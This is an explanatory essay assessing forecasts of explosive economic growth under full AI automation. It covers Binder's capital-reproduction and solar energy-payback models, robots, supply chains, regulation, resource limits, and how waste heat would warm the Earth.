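Replacing workers slows growth only a little because Binder's machines are cheap for the work they do. A $30,000 robot that does $30-an-hour work around the clock pays for itself in about six weeks. On Carlsmith's central estimate of the brain's computing power, one server with eight AI chips replaces about 130 office workers. Growth is more sensitive to these prices than Binder suggests. In his own table for emergency staffing, a tenfold increase in robot and chip costs cuts the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46 a year, although his later essay says such an increase would not significantly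 affect growth. A tenfold increase also falls short of Carlsmith's upper estimate, which is a hundred times his central one. At that level, a server would replace 1.3 workers, at more than $300,000 each. Commenting as djbinder, Binder concedes that computing costs a thousand times higher could slow growth considerably, but he expects they would soon fall.

The table assumes that mining and fuel extraction need twice as much equipment as now. The copper ore being mined has fallen from about 2% metal in 1900 to about 0.5% today, and an economy ten times larger would need ore of roughly 0.15%. Near 0.1%, the copper sits inside ordinary rock, and extracting it takes at least a hundred times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, so Binder doesn't expect poorer copper ore to stop growth. Oil is a bigger problem, because building four times today's stock of capital would use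 up most of the remaining reserves.

An economy that gave up fossil fuels would grow more slowly. With emergency staffing but no construction lags, Binder finds a rate of 0.45 a year for solar panels with batteries and 0.50 for nuclear power, at the costs he expects for 2030, both well below the 0.70 in the table. The headline doubling time of 1.2 years is therefore probably too short for a solar-powered economy, and Binder puts its doubling time closer to two years than one. The energy needed to build the panels also limits growth, and he examines this limit in Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

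Construction lags slow growth because materials produce nothing while they sit in a half-finished factory. Binder assumes a lag of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The six-month lag corresponds to about a year of building, because materials arrive throughout construction and the last ones arrive just before the factory opens.

How much to consume is a choice, and it affects growth more than any other factor. The final row uses a standard formula for the best trade-off between consuming now and consuming later, which leaves a little over half of the possible growth. The formula assumes a single planner who looks after everyone, which no real economy has.

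Binder repeated the free-labour step for 18 industrial countries, using coarser data. Excluding Britain and Ireland, whose figures he considers unreliable, the results range from 0.39 a year in Germany to 0.68 in France, so they don't depend on some peculiarity of the American economy. All the results assume full automation, which no country has.

### Getting there from today's economy

The Von Neumann rate applies to an economy that already has the best proportions for growth, and today's economy is far from them. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output but would make up 17% in the fastest-growing mix. Houses, shops and hospitals can't be used to build turbines, and dismantling them for parts would save a few months at most.

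Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the transition without letting anyone's consumption fall below its present level. Production of machinery and metals can double within months because it is so small now. Energy grows the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and power plants need a lot of capital. Its output can't double in the first two years even if the economy reinvests everything it can. If the economy saves half its output and new construction takes half a year to start producing, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and doubles again in another 2.3.

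These figures can be used to check the forecasts in Habryka's debate of when energy use will rise a thousandfold, which takes ten doublings. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvests half its output would double in 20 months. If each of the last eight doublings took that long, the whole rise would take about 20 years from full automation. Kokotajlo's four-year lag therefore requires much better technology than today's, and Erdil's median date of 2177 requires either that full automation come late or that something hold growth back.

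### How growth could speed up

Some of the improvement could come without inventions. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how producers would work if labour cost almost nothing. They wouldn't need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. They would build cheaper machines that wore out sooner, because an economy that doubled every year would grow a billionfold over the life of a 30-year machine, and the machine's output would hardly matter for nearly all of that time. They would also bring back older methods. A steel mill of 1947 employed many more people than a modern one but used less machinery per tonne of steel. If robots cost about 8% of a human's wage, the old mill could be more economical.

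Binder's central estimate with these changes is a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or a doubling every four to eight months. The rate is 1.12 a year with only the better-supported changes, which are removing what only human workers need and reviving old methods where the products are easy to compare. The higher figures require comparing goods whose quality has changed over 70 years. The whole range assumes that AI eliminates regulatory delays and matches the fastest building times anyone has achieved.

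Faster machines help less and less as construction lags grow in proportion to the doubling time. In the simplest case, where capital reproduces itself at rate a and every new unit waits L years before it starts work, growth satisfies

g = a × e^(−gL)

With a lag of half a year, doubling a from 1 to 2 raises g only from 0.70 to 1.13. Beyond some point, engineers would gain more by shortening the lag than by making machines more productive.

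Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) covers a longer period, which it divides into three stages. In the first, AI directs manual workers, who wear cameras and microphones and get advice from it moment to moment. AI also reorganises their firms. Better individual work might double output, better organisation might triple it, and moving former office workers into manual jobs might double it again, for a combined increase of about tenfold. In the second stage, robots and other machines replace the workers and build more of themselves. The third stage is nanotechnology, in which very small machines assemble things at close to the physical limits of speed.

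The tenfold gain looks too high. Binder cites data showing that a manufacturing plant at the 90th percentile produces about 50% more from the same inputs than an average one, and he thinks better management and similar changes could close about a third of that gap, for a gain of roughly 15%. Forethought, however, compares whole firms instead of plants and may be measuring output per worker. People with better instructions would also need more steel and electricity to produce ten times as much. Even in Binder's fully automated model, with emergency staffing and no construction lags, energy production takes nearly five years to grow eightfold.

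For the second stage, Forethought estimates an initial doubling time of around a year. One method is based on American factories, which each year produce about half the value of their equipment and buildings. Naively, they could double in two years, and good management by AI would shorten that. The other method calculates how long a robot takes to earn back its cost. A $100,000 robot earning $240,000 a year would need five months. Accounting for the new factories needed raises the estimate to between one and two years, and savings on human planning then lower it to one. The note's appendix gives a less confident final estimate of "a few years". Agreement with Binder is also weaker support than it seems, because the researchers credit him and a colleague with suggesting the factory method.

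Later growth would accelerate if experience made robots cheaper to build. By analogy with other industries, Forethought expects the growth rate to double after every one to five doublings in the number of robots. If it took three, and the number of robots initially doubled in a year, ten doublings would take under five and a half years instead of ten. Energy equipment has improved more slowly, with production having to double between two and ten times to halve the cost. At the slow end of that range, ten doublings would bring no acceleration. The researchers acknowledge that one slow-improving technology like this could hold back everything else.

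One upper limit on how fast an automated economy could grow comes from biology. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so it is physically possible for complex things to copy themselves that quickly. But flies reproduce by feeding on existing fruit, and nobody has shown that anything that fast could build a power station.

### Robots

All these estimates assume robots that can do everything manual workers do. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require spatial reasoning and a sense of how objects move. He thinks control has been a bigger obstacle than hardware. Technicians have handled radioactive material through remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with a hook that has two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

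This is good evidence that much skilled work doesn't require hands as dexterous as ours. But today's AI-controlled robots fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes, which is much easier than repairing a high-voltage line. Forethought expects physical work to be automated later than office work, partly because recordings of physical tasks are scarce and expensive to collect. Such a delay would make the growth start later without slowing it afterward.

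According to IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025), the Japanese company FANUC has run a factory near Mount Fuji since 2001 where robots assemble other FANUC robots around the clock. But assembly is only one step in making a robot, and the most recent doubling of the world's robot population took six years.

Durability may be a greater concern than price. Binder compares a robot's parts to those of a car. If a robot lasted as many working hours as a car that covers 250,000 kilometres at 50 kilometres an hour, it would wear out after 5,000 hours, or seven months of continuous work. Replacing a $30,000 robot that often would cost about $52,000 a year, still far less than the $260,000 of labour that Binder credits it with. Short-lived robots would slow growth about as much as robots a few times more expensive, which Binder's tenfold case allows for.

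### The supply chain

In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, imagined robot factories that build more robot factories until they cover the Nevada desert. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) replies that nobody can ramp up production of one high-end product without also ramping up all its components and the mines and transport that supply them. The article concludes that the robot revolution will come but take decades at best.

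The point about components is right, and it invalidates any forecast that counts only the robots. But Binder's calculation includes the mines, transport and machine tools, and still gives a doubling time of about a year. The need to expand the whole supply chain explains why the first doubling of energy takes several years. It would take decades only if people also kept doing slow work along the chain, as the article assumes, but under full automation they wouldn't.

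Averaging across industries can still hide a bottleneck. Binder has figures for what each of 398 industries buys, but figures for the capital they hold only for about 70 broader groups, so he assumes a chip fab has the same capital per dollar of output as other industries in its group. He accepts that semiconductors might be a bottleneck hidden inside a larger sector, though he doubts it. The model also treats the United States as a closed economy, while the most advanced lithography machines come from a single Dutch company. A shortage of one machine that only a few specialists know how to build can delay growth even in an economy that doubles its steel and concrete every year.

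Forethought's researchers guess that raw materials won't be the bottleneck. Their reason, given in a forum version of *The Industrial Explosion*, is that past shortages have never capped economic growth. But industries had decades to find substitutes when the economy grew by a few percent a year, and they would have only months if it doubled annually.

### Why many economists expect far less

Many economists expect AI to add at most a few percentage points to growth. Binder cites an estimate by a Nobel laureate, evidently Daron Acemoglu, that AI will raise American GDP by about 1% over ten years. Such estimates typically multiply the share of work that AI can take over by the cost saving on each task. If AI did 5% of all work 15% more cheaply, the gain would be 0.75%. Binder objects that the estimate in effect holds AI's abilities at their 2023 level. Although this is an opponent's summary,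 the assumptions do differ, and a forecast of partial automation over one decade doesn't contradict a calculation about full automation at some unstated date.

Economists are divided on that second case. Anton Korinek, who studies the economics of AI, says on the podcast Clearer Thinking that about two-thirds of all output now goes to pay for labour. A machine that could replace all labour would differ from earlier inventions, which replaced some tasks and made workers more useful at the rest. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) quotes him as saying that if the quest for artificial general intelligence succeeds, it is possible that "labor itself becomes optional for the economy".

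Economic theory also allows capital to accumulate faster. *Does a need for broad automation really place a speed limit* grants that today's capital stock couldn't be expanded tenfold in ten years with today's technology, but argues that theory sets no limit on how productive new equipment can be. Binder goes further, saying that anyone who forecasts slow growth is implicitly forecasting that full automation won't happen, which he calls a claim about technology, not economics.

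He is right about the central disagreement but overstates the point. Even where full automation is possible, its cost, people's willingness to invest and the spread of new methods are still economic questions. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, describes how tractors spread widely only after engineers had adapted them to many kinds of farm work. Electricity spread in a similar way. Binder answers that AI would be more like a wave of skilled workers than a new machine, and that slow adoption would delay the growth without preventing it. That reply works well for software, but a factory designed around human hands has to change much more before it can run without them.

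The dispute is partly about what to measure. If steel output rose a thousandfold, the price of steel would collapse, so steel's contribution to GDP would rise far less. Human services such as babysitting would become relatively expensive. GDP could therefore grow moderately while physical production grew enormously, and energy use depends mostly on physical production.

### Demand, permits and competition

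A fully automated economy would still need demand for what its machines make, and automation would take away the wages with which most people buy things. Binder replies that people's wants are far from satisfied. Giving everyone on Earth the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, though owners or governments would have to pay for it or share what the machines produce. A tenfold rise accounts for only 3.3 of the ten doublings in a thousandfold rise. Output beyond what that living standard requires would have to serve other purposes, such as weapons, computing or the AI systems' own goals.

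Permits and protests could slow growth. According to Forethought's summary of a podcast with Binder, he found that the economy would double every year even under "heavy regulation". The closest test of this in his tables is a two-year lag for structures, which corresponds to about four years of building. With emergency staffing and little delay for equipment, that lag cuts growth from 0.79 to just under 0.5 a year, which is still explosive by any historical standard. Permit delays may matter less than construction delays, because waiting for a permit ties up less capital than a half-built factory and firms can apply early. A firm limit on land, emissions or the number of power plants would restrict growth more, because it caps the size of the economy instead of delaying each project.

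Binder doubts that such limits would last. If one American state banned the robots, the factories would move to another, and if the United States banned them, China could build a much larger industrial base. Differences in investment compound quickly. If two countries started at the same size and could each grow at 0.80 a year, but one reinvested only half its output, that country would be half the other's size after two years and about a fiftieth after ten. Even a small group of investors could start this growth. In Part 2, an automated sector that receives 0.1% of GDP a year from outside matches the rest of the economy in about twelve years.

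This puts a country that holds back alone at a disadvantage, but a joint agreement is still possible. Mines, power plants and chip fabs are large, so they are easier for inspectors or satellites to find than a computer program is. The builders would also depend at first on a few suppliers of advanced chips, which governments can control. Binder's claim that people could build an automated economy "almost anywhere" is more convincing once the technology has spread than at the beginning.

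The growth tables can't show how often restraint would fail, because that is a political question. The person who cross-posted Moorhouse's podcast *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) to the Effective Altruism Forum argued more broadly that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but reveals very little about how likely it is. A government that wanted to prevent one would have the best chance in the first few years, before energy production had doubled once and while the new factories still needed equipment from the old economy.

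## How quickly power systems can repay the energy that builds them

In Binder's model, energy is the slowest of the important industries to expand, partly because power plants take energy to build. Making a solar panel, for example, requires purifying silicon, smelting aluminium and melting glass. The energy payback time is how long the panel must then run to produce as much energy as its construction used. This payback time limits how fast a power system can multiply.

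### Why payback time limits growth

Suppose it takes e joules to add one watt of average output. Since a watt is a joule per second, that watt needs e seconds to pay back its cost, so e is also the payback time, written τ. If a power system with output P puts everything it generates into building more of itself, its output rises by P/τ in each unit of time. The growth rate g and the doubling time T then have these limits:

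g ≤ 1/τ and T ≥ 0.69 × τ

Part 4 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives the example of a panel that takes 100 megajoules (MJ, a million joules) to build and yields 10 MJ a day. Its energy payback time is ten days, so an economy that ran on such panels could grow by at most 10% a day, doubling in about a week. Doubling takes less than the payback time because the panels finished on the first day help power the building of the next ones.

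If only a share s of the energy output goes into new power equipment, growth is at most s/τ. An economy that used four-fifths of its power for computing and other uses would need five weeks to double with the same type of panel.

Some analysts calculate payback time by comparing the energy used to make a solar panel with the electricity it delivers. More often, analysts credit the panel with the fuel that a power station would have burned to make the same electricity, which makes the payback time look two or three times shorter. Binder counts delivered electricity, which is the right choice here because a solar-powered factory can use only the electricity its panels deliver.

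### Solar power with present technology

Binder extends the idea from panels to whole industries. A sector's payback time is how long its equipment takes to make enough of its own product to replace itself, including what every supplier uses. He calculates it from the same input-output tables as before, assuming full automation, emergency staffing and no capital that only serves human workers. The table compares today's mix of fuels with an economy run entirely on electricity from ordinary solar farms.

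| | Payback, today's fuels | Payback, all-electric solar economy |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity generation | 30 days | 572 days |
| Oil and gas extraction | 41 days | 4 days |
| Machine tools | 29 days | 29 days |
| Iron and steel | 18 days | 19 days |
| Computing | 10 days | 10 days |
| Growth limit for the whole economy | 1.15 a year | 0.48 a year |

In the solar economy, electricity generation takes about 1.6 years to make back what went into building it, twenty times as long as the next slowest industry, machine tools. That alone would cap growth at 0.64 a year. Including the other industries' needs lowers the cap to 0.48 a year, a doubling time of 1.4 years.

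The payback time rises from 30 days to 572 partly because, in an all-electric economy, the power sector must also supply the heat that steel mills and cement kilns now get from burning coal and gas. Other researchers' estimates, built up from the materials in each technology, also come to around a year for present-day energy sources, so the method alone doesn't explain the slow payback.

Faster energy production would increase growth only up to a point. In Binder's model, making energy completely free while leaving the rest of today's economy unchanged raises the growth limit from 1.15 to only about 1.5 a year, because machine tools and steel then limit growth.

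### The energy in materials

Engineers can shorten the payback time by using less material or by spending less energy on each kilogram of it. The energy used to make a material, from raw resources to finished product, is its embodied energy. Thermodynamics sets a minimum for this energy, called the Gibbs free energy of synthesis, which for most materials is between a few megajoules and a few tens of megajoules per kilogram. Separating aluminium from the oxygen in its ore takes at least 29 MJ per kilogram of metal, and industry now uses about 76 MJ. For steel, the minimum is about 7 MJ per kilogram, and industry now uses 13 MJ.

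The remaining gap is smaller than it looks, because embodied energy figures usually count the fuel burned to generate electricity, not just the electricity itself. Much of the gap would disappear if the electricity came directly from panels. According to Binder, the best iron and aluminium plants already come within a factor of about two of the minimum, and decades of engineering have hardly changed that ratio. Getting closer generally requires extra heat-recovery equipment, which also takes energy to build.

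The theoretical minimum energy for extracting copper is below zero, because its sulphide ores release more energy as the sulphur oxidises than the metal takes to extract. In practice, most of the energy goes into digging up and crushing about 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of copper. A superintelligence might find better processes for many materials, but for the bulk metals these could reduce energy use by only a small factor, so large savings have to come from using less material.

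### A solar farm that lasts one year

Most of an ordinary solar panel's mass helps it survive 25 years outdoors, but a fast-growing economy doesn't need panels to last that long. Binder therefore designs every part of his system to last one year.

His panel is a plastic film weighing about 100 grams per square metre, similar to the sheeting that farmers lay over vegetable beds. A machine unrolls it across the ground and pins it down with steel staples. Inside are two layers of perovskite, a type of light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. A sunny site receives about 200 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night. The film converts 25% of that, and dust, heat and wiring take away a fifth of the result:

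200 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 40 watts per square metre

Making a square metre takes about 4.1 MJ, so the film alone would pay for itself in 1.2 days.

The system also has to supply power through the night and carry it to the factories. For storage, Binder chooses iron-air batteries, which charge by turning iron oxide into iron and discharge by letting the iron rust again. They return only about 55% of the energy put into them, while lithium-ion batteries return 85 to 90% but need about ten times as much material for the same storage. Bare aluminium cables on steel towers carry the power. The table gives payback times for the complete system, and its last column shows what they would be if industry could make every material with the least energy thermodynamics allows.

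| Distance to users | No storage | With storage | With storage, minimum energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 km | 1.7 days | 4.3 days | 1.2 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days | 1.4 days |
| 500 km | 6.7 days | 7.2 days | 2.2 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days | 3.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43.1 days | 28.4 days | 9.9 days |

When power is sent 1,000 km, cables and converters account for almost two-thirds of the energy needed to build the system, and the panels for only a sixth. Batteries save energy overall at that distance, because a line without them has to carry the whole midday peak and needs about two and a half times as much conductor. Factories next to the panels would avoid most of the energy needed for transmission. Binder warns against taking the precise numbers too seriously, but he considers an energy payback time of around ten days fairly robust because the energy is spread over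 many materials and components.

The film's short lifetime does little to slow growth this fast. If the film lasted only three months and the system doubled every 16 days, the panels that needed replacing would have been made when production was about a fiftieth as large.

### Factories and delays

A ten-day payback would allow a doubling every week if smelters and cable factories took no energy to build. They do take energy, and faster growth increases the share of it that each product has to account for. If a machine runs for 20 years, the energy used to build it is spread over 20 years of products. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, most machines are only weeks old, so that energy is spread over only a few weeks of products.

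Binder measures this cost by a machine's breakeven time, which is how long it must run before the energy passing through it equals the energy that built it. A smelting cell built to last one year embodies 2.6 terajoules (TJ, a trillion joules), and the aluminium it makes in that year embodies 62 TJ, so it breaks even in about 16 days. If a production step adds τᵢ days to the payback time and its machinery breaks even in bᵢ days, growth at rate g raises that step's contribution to τᵢ(1 + g × bᵢ). Adding up all the steps gives an equation for the fastest possible growth:

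τ₀ × g + K × g² = 1

Here τ₀ is the energy payback time of 10.4 days if building the factories took no energy, and K, the sum of τᵢ × bᵢ over all steps, is 154 when time is in days. The solution is a growth rate g of 0.054 per day, or a doubling every 13 days.

Delays stretch this to 16 days. Most of the factories would take two to three weeks to build, and the hottest ones up to five, because their linings crack if they heat up too quickly. Refining copper takes about a week, and a panel unrolled at sunset produces nothing until morning. The 16-day estimate is for factories that stand close together. But Binder finds that even if every transfer between them took 12 days, the shortest doubling time would be at most about a month, for systems with or without storage.

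### How reliable the 16 days are

Nobody has built such a system, and several parts don't exist at scale. Perovskite double-layer cells have reached 28% efficiency in laboratories, but no company mass-produces them. The catalyst the battery needs has run for only hundreds of hours, far less than the 8,760 hours in a year. No robots can lay out solar fields and put up power lines without human help.

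Many of the numbers come from an AI model. Binder developed the design with the help of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. He used a later version of Claude to work out the lightest possible factory for each of the 36 production steps, and he had Claude estimate how long each factory would take to build. No working plant confirms the estimates, and an error shared by all of them would not average out.

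Binder tests his factory estimates against real data by replacing his lightweight factories with the capital that American industry held in 2017. This raises the doubling time from 13 to 32 days, before delays. The test doesn't cover the designs of the film, battery and cables, which provide most of the improvement over today's solar farms. If these components took ten times as much energy to build as he thinks, the equation above would give a doubling time of 81 days, still shorter than the four to eight months he estimates for an automated economy without new inventions.

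A bigger concern is that the calculation covers only power equipment and the factories that make it, while a growing economy also needs vehicles, robots and computer chips. These have longer supply chains, and Binder accepts that they could be slower to multiply and that their growth is harder to calculate from basic physics. Leaving industries out can only make the estimate too short, so 16 days is a lower limit, not a forecast. If the rest of industry stayed as it is now, even free energy would allow a doubling only about every five and a half months. A reader commenting on Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suggested that chip production might become the bottleneck after the fourth doubling, even if it wasn't one at the start.

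Very small self-copying machines would need energy storage and transmission, as Binder's solar farm does, unless they did all their work where they collected the energy. If they did, he can't rule out a doubling time of several days.

### Running out of materials

Binder also compares how much of each element his system needs with world reserves, the known deposits that companies can mine profitably today. Resources are a larger category that also includes known deposits too poor or too difficult to mine now. The last column below shows reserves divided by the requirement.

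| Element | Needed for 100 TW (million tonnes) | Reserves (million tonnes) | Reserves run out at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cesium | 0.31 | 0.19 or less | 61 TW |
| Iodine | 9.1 | 6.3 | 69 TW |
| Tin | 1.2 | 6.0 | 480 TW |
| Nickel | 25.9 | 140 | 540 TW |
| Copper | 88.4 | 980 | 1,100 TW |
| Lead | 6.1 | 95 | 1,600 TW |
| Iron | 2,751 | 87,000 | 3,200 TW |

In his own summary, Binder gives looser limits than these figures, around 100 TW for cesium and iodine and near 1 PW for tin. He expects copper to run short only once panels cover most of the land. But covering the land would take 5.3 billion tonnes of copper, over five times the reserves. That much exists only if geologists are right about undiscovered deposits. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts the total including those deposits at 5 to 6 billion tonnes.

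These limits would force design changes before they stopped growth. Iodine can be extracted from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks a perovskite without cesium should be possible. An aluminium cable can carry the same current as a copper one at half the weight, though it is thicker. Builders could also return to silicon panels. *Metals Production Requirements for Rapid Photovoltaics Deployment* (2015) found that even if silicon panels supplied all the world's electricity in 2030, silicon production would not have to grow faster than metals production has grown in the past. But ordinary silicon panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, so returning to them would lose most of perovskite's speed advantage.

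Mines would have to expand as quickly as the solar farms. Adding a second 18 TW takes about 16 million tonnes of copper, and the world now mines 23 million tonnes a year. Adding it in 16 days would require mining copper about 16 times as fast as today, and the next doubling would require twice that rate. Binder thinks mining is unlikely to slow growth much, because the equipment has a short payback time. His table counts the material for only one generation of equipment, which lasts one year. Once expansion stopped, the operators would have to recycle nearly all of that material every year.

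### Why the land can supply only 6 PW

Covering all the land on Earth, 149 million square kilometres, at 40 watts per square metre would yield about 6 PW. The Earth receives 173 PW of sunlight, and four reductions account for the difference:

173 × 0.29 × 0.59 × 0.25 × 0.8 ≈ 6 PW

Land makes up 29% of Earth's surface. Air and clouds cut the average sunlight from about 340 to 200 watts per square metre, a factor of 0.59. The film converts a quarter of that light, and dust, heat and wiring reduce the electricity output by a fifth. The resulting 6 PW is still a generous estimate, because it assumes average sunlight even in Antarctica and Scotland and leaves no room for farms, forests or cities.

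Larger figures for the Earth therefore require more than panels on land. Shulman's million watts per person comes to 8 PW, and Davidson and colleagues' 3,000-fold increase in energy capture comes to 57 PW. Covering the land and oceans with perfect two-layer cells, which could convert about 46% of sunlight, would give around 38 PW after the same losses. Reaching 57 PW would require even better cells, or counting captured heat as well as electricity.

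Six petawatts is about 320 times the world's present energy supply. By Binder's ratio in Part 1, each unit of electricity can replace up to three units of fuel, so 6 PW of electricity could match a 950-fold increase in supply. A thousandfold rise in energy use would slightly exceed what this kind of panel could deliver from all the land on Earth.

### Fossil fuels, fission and fusion

According to Binder, fossil fuel, nuclear fission and solar power systems near their physical limits could all generate as much energy in days to weeks as it took to build them. He considers wind and hydropower too limited in scale to compete.

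An economy can grow more than twice as fast with today's fossil fuels as with today's solar farms. An AI-run economy would therefore have reason to start with fossil fuels if speed mattered, and could keep using them for some time if its owner ignored the climate. Oil would run short first. People have used only 16% of the recoverable natural gas, and Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* projects that gas will become a constraint when the economy is eight to ten times its present size. About 9,600 billion tonnes of recoverable coal remain. At 25 billion joules per tonne, that coal could supply the world's present energy use for about 400 years, but it would last only 15 months at 6 PW.

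Fission plants can run day and night and need little land, so the 6 PW ceiling doesn't apply to them, but they are slow to build. The equation for construction lags in the previous section, g = a × e^(−gL), gives a rough estimate of how much this slows growth. If a plant produces the energy used to build it in ten days, a is 36.5 a year, and the doubling time without a lag is one week. If the plant takes a year to build and its materials sit unused for half a year on average, the doubling time rises to about two months. If it takes five years to build, the doubling time is about six months. Both are still very fast by today's standards, so slow construction is a reason to prefer solar panels at first but doesn't rule out fission.

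With today's construction methods, fission has a slight lead over solar power with batteries at 2030 costs, but that lead nearly disappears by 2035. Fusion remains speculative, and Binder expects fusion plants to be at least as large and slow to build as fission plants. Fusion could become more attractive to an AI-run economy once land for solar panels runs short.

### From 18 TW to 6 PW

Growing from 18 TW, slightly less than today's energy supply, to 6 PW is a 333-fold increase, or 8.4 doublings. The table gives the time this would take at several growth rates.

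| Assumption | Doubling time | Time for 8.4 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate of solar capacity, 2015–2025 | 2.9 years | 25 years |
| Full automation, solar power with four-hour batteries | 1.5 years | 13 years |
| Full automation, Binder's headline rate | 1.2 years | 10 years |
| Free energy, otherwise present technology | 5.5 months | 4 years |
| One-year solar farms, all other industries keeping up | 16 days | 4.5 months |

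The 13-year figure is optimistic because it leaves out construction lags and assumes that the economy reinvests all its output. Four hours of storage is also too little for reliable solar power, as a reader pointed out in a comment on Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, and Binder agreed. None of the rows includes the slow start from today's economy. With that start included and half of output reinvested, the rates in the previous section imply that the whole rise would take about 17 years from full automation.

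Actual solar power is starting from a much lower level. The panels installed by the end of 2025 can produce 2,392 GW in full sun, but averaged over nights and cloudy days they deliver only 0.3 to 0.4 TW, about 14 doublings short of 6 PW. If capacity kept doubling every 2.9 years, solar power would match today's whole energy supply in about 17 years and reach 6 PW in about 41, with people still doing the work. Trends rarely continue through that many doublings, but this one has held up well so far. *Metals Production Requirements for Rapid Photovoltaics Deployment* put solar growth at 30% a year in 2015, and capacity grew by an average of 27% a year over the following decade.

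Energy payback doesn't limit solar power's growth now. With growth of 27% a year and a payback time of 1 to 1.6 years, building new panels takes about a quarter to two-fifths of the energy that existing ones produce. The industry could grow considerably faster before it used up its own output, and it can also use energy from coal and gas.

Growth would probably slow before the land was full. *Beyond 2050* (2025), a study of how the world's solar and wind systems will shift from expansion to replacement, found that fast deployment of solar panels leads to overproduction and then to swings in factory output. The effect would be much stronger at the speeds in the table. If panels lasted one year and the system doubled every 16 days, the factories would end up able to make 16 times as many panels as replacement required. Even if panels lasted 25 years and the system grew at 0.45 a year, the factories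 would have about 11 times the capacity needed. An owner who foresaw this would have little reason to build the last factories, so the final doublings would take longer than the earlier ones.

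## How much energy can be used on Earth before waste heat makes it too hot

Solar panels on all of Earth's land could deliver about 6 PW, and fission or fusion could add to that. But using power produces heat, which may limit energy use on Earth before land or fuel does.

Nearly all the energy that people and machines use ends up as heat. A computer chip converts its electricity to heat almost at once. A lorry's motion warms its brakes, its tyres and the air, and the light from a lamp warms the walls that absorb it. Some energy stays stored for a while, such as the energy in smelted aluminium, which is released only as the metal corrodes. An economy devoted almost entirely to construction could store a noticeable share of its energy this way, but running what it had built would still produce heat.

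### The planet's heat balance

Space is almost a vacuum, so the Earth can't cool down by warming its surroundings. It loses heat only as infrared radiation. The Stefan-Boltzmann law gives the power that each square metre of an ideal surface radiates at temperature T, in kelvins:

j = σT⁴, with σ = 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W per m² per K⁴

A surface radiates heat in proportion to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so if that temperature rises 1%, it radiates about 4% more. So a planet that receives extra heat warms until it radiates that much more, and then its temperature stabilizes.

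Sunlight delivers 1,360 watts to each square metre that faces the Sun, or 340 averaged over the whole globe. Clouds, ice and ground reflect about 30% of it, a fraction called the albedo, and the Earth absorbs the other 238 watts. An ideal surface radiating 238 watts per square metre would have a temperature of 255 K, or −18 °C. The Earth's actual average is about 288 K, or 15 °C, because greenhouse gases absorb much of the radiation from the ground and send part of it back.

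Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, put all this into one equation:

(S/4)(1 − A) + Q = τσT⁴

S is the sunlight, A the albedo and Q the waste heat per square metre. The factor τ, about 0.61 for the Earth, is the share of the ground's radiation that escapes after the greenhouse effect. Solving for the warming gives

ΔT = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

The table applies this to several amounts of new heat, spread evenly over the Earth's 510 million square kilometres.

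| New heat | Times 20 TW | Watts per m² | Warming without feedbacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 TW (roughly today) | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 °C |
| 1 PW | 50 | 2.0 | 0.6 °C |
| 2 PW | 100 | 3.9 | 1.2 °C |
| 6 PW | 300 | 12 | 3.5 °C |
| 20 PW | 1,000 | 39 | 11 °C |
| 57 PW | 2,850 | 112 | 29 °C |
| 200 PW | 10,000 | 392 | 79 °C |

Waste heat hardly affects the global climate at present. It adds about 0.039 watts per square metre, and Balbi and Lingam cite an estimate of 2.7 for the greenhouse gases that people have added, almost 70 times as much. If energy use rose a hundredfold, waste heat would reach 3.9 watts per square metre, close to the heating from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air.

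Waste heat would become noticeable earlier in cities and industrial regions, because it is concentrated where people use energy. *Macroeconomic dynamics in a finite world based on thermodynamic potential* cites forecasts that heat from cities will warm whole continents 0.4 to 0.9 °C by 2100.

### Where the formula stops working

The formula assumes that the atmosphere, clouds and ice stay as they are, but warmer air holds more water vapour, a greenhouse gas, and melting snow and ice uncover darker ground. With these feedbacks, climate scientists usually estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 3 °C, not the 1.2 °C in the table. If waste heat acts in roughly the same way, 2 PW of it would also warm the Earth by about 3 °C, and 6 PW by about 9 °C.

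The same scaling gives 30 °C for a thousandfold rise, but it isn't reliable for so large an increase. Even the 11 °C in the table would be disastrous. Balbi and Lingam cite research suggesting that rapid warming of 6 °C could cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and that at 12 °C heat stress would make large parts of the Earth uninhabitable for humans and most other mammals.

Somewhere in this range the formula fails completely. Above a certain temperature, the air contains so much water vapour that the planet radiates hardly any more heat as the ground gets hotter. If heat keeps arriving faster than the planet can radiate it, the surface warms until the oceans have evaporated, which is called a runaway greenhouse. *The runaway greenhouse radius inflation effect* (2019) puts the threshold for an Earth-like planet at about 1.06 times present sunlight, using a model that treats the atmosphere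 as a single column of air. *Increased insolation threshold for runaway greenhouse processes on Earth like planets* (Leconte et al., 2013) reports a higher threshold, using a global climate model.

With 6% more sunlight, Earth would absorb 14 more watts per square metre, or 7.3 PW in total. If waste heat warms Earth as much as the same amount of absorbed sunlight, the single-column model's threshold is only about 380 times today's energy supply. Shulman's million watts per person, or 8 PW in total, would exceed that threshold if the power came from fission or fusion, but he assumed solar power, which makes a large difference.

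### New heat and redirected sunlight

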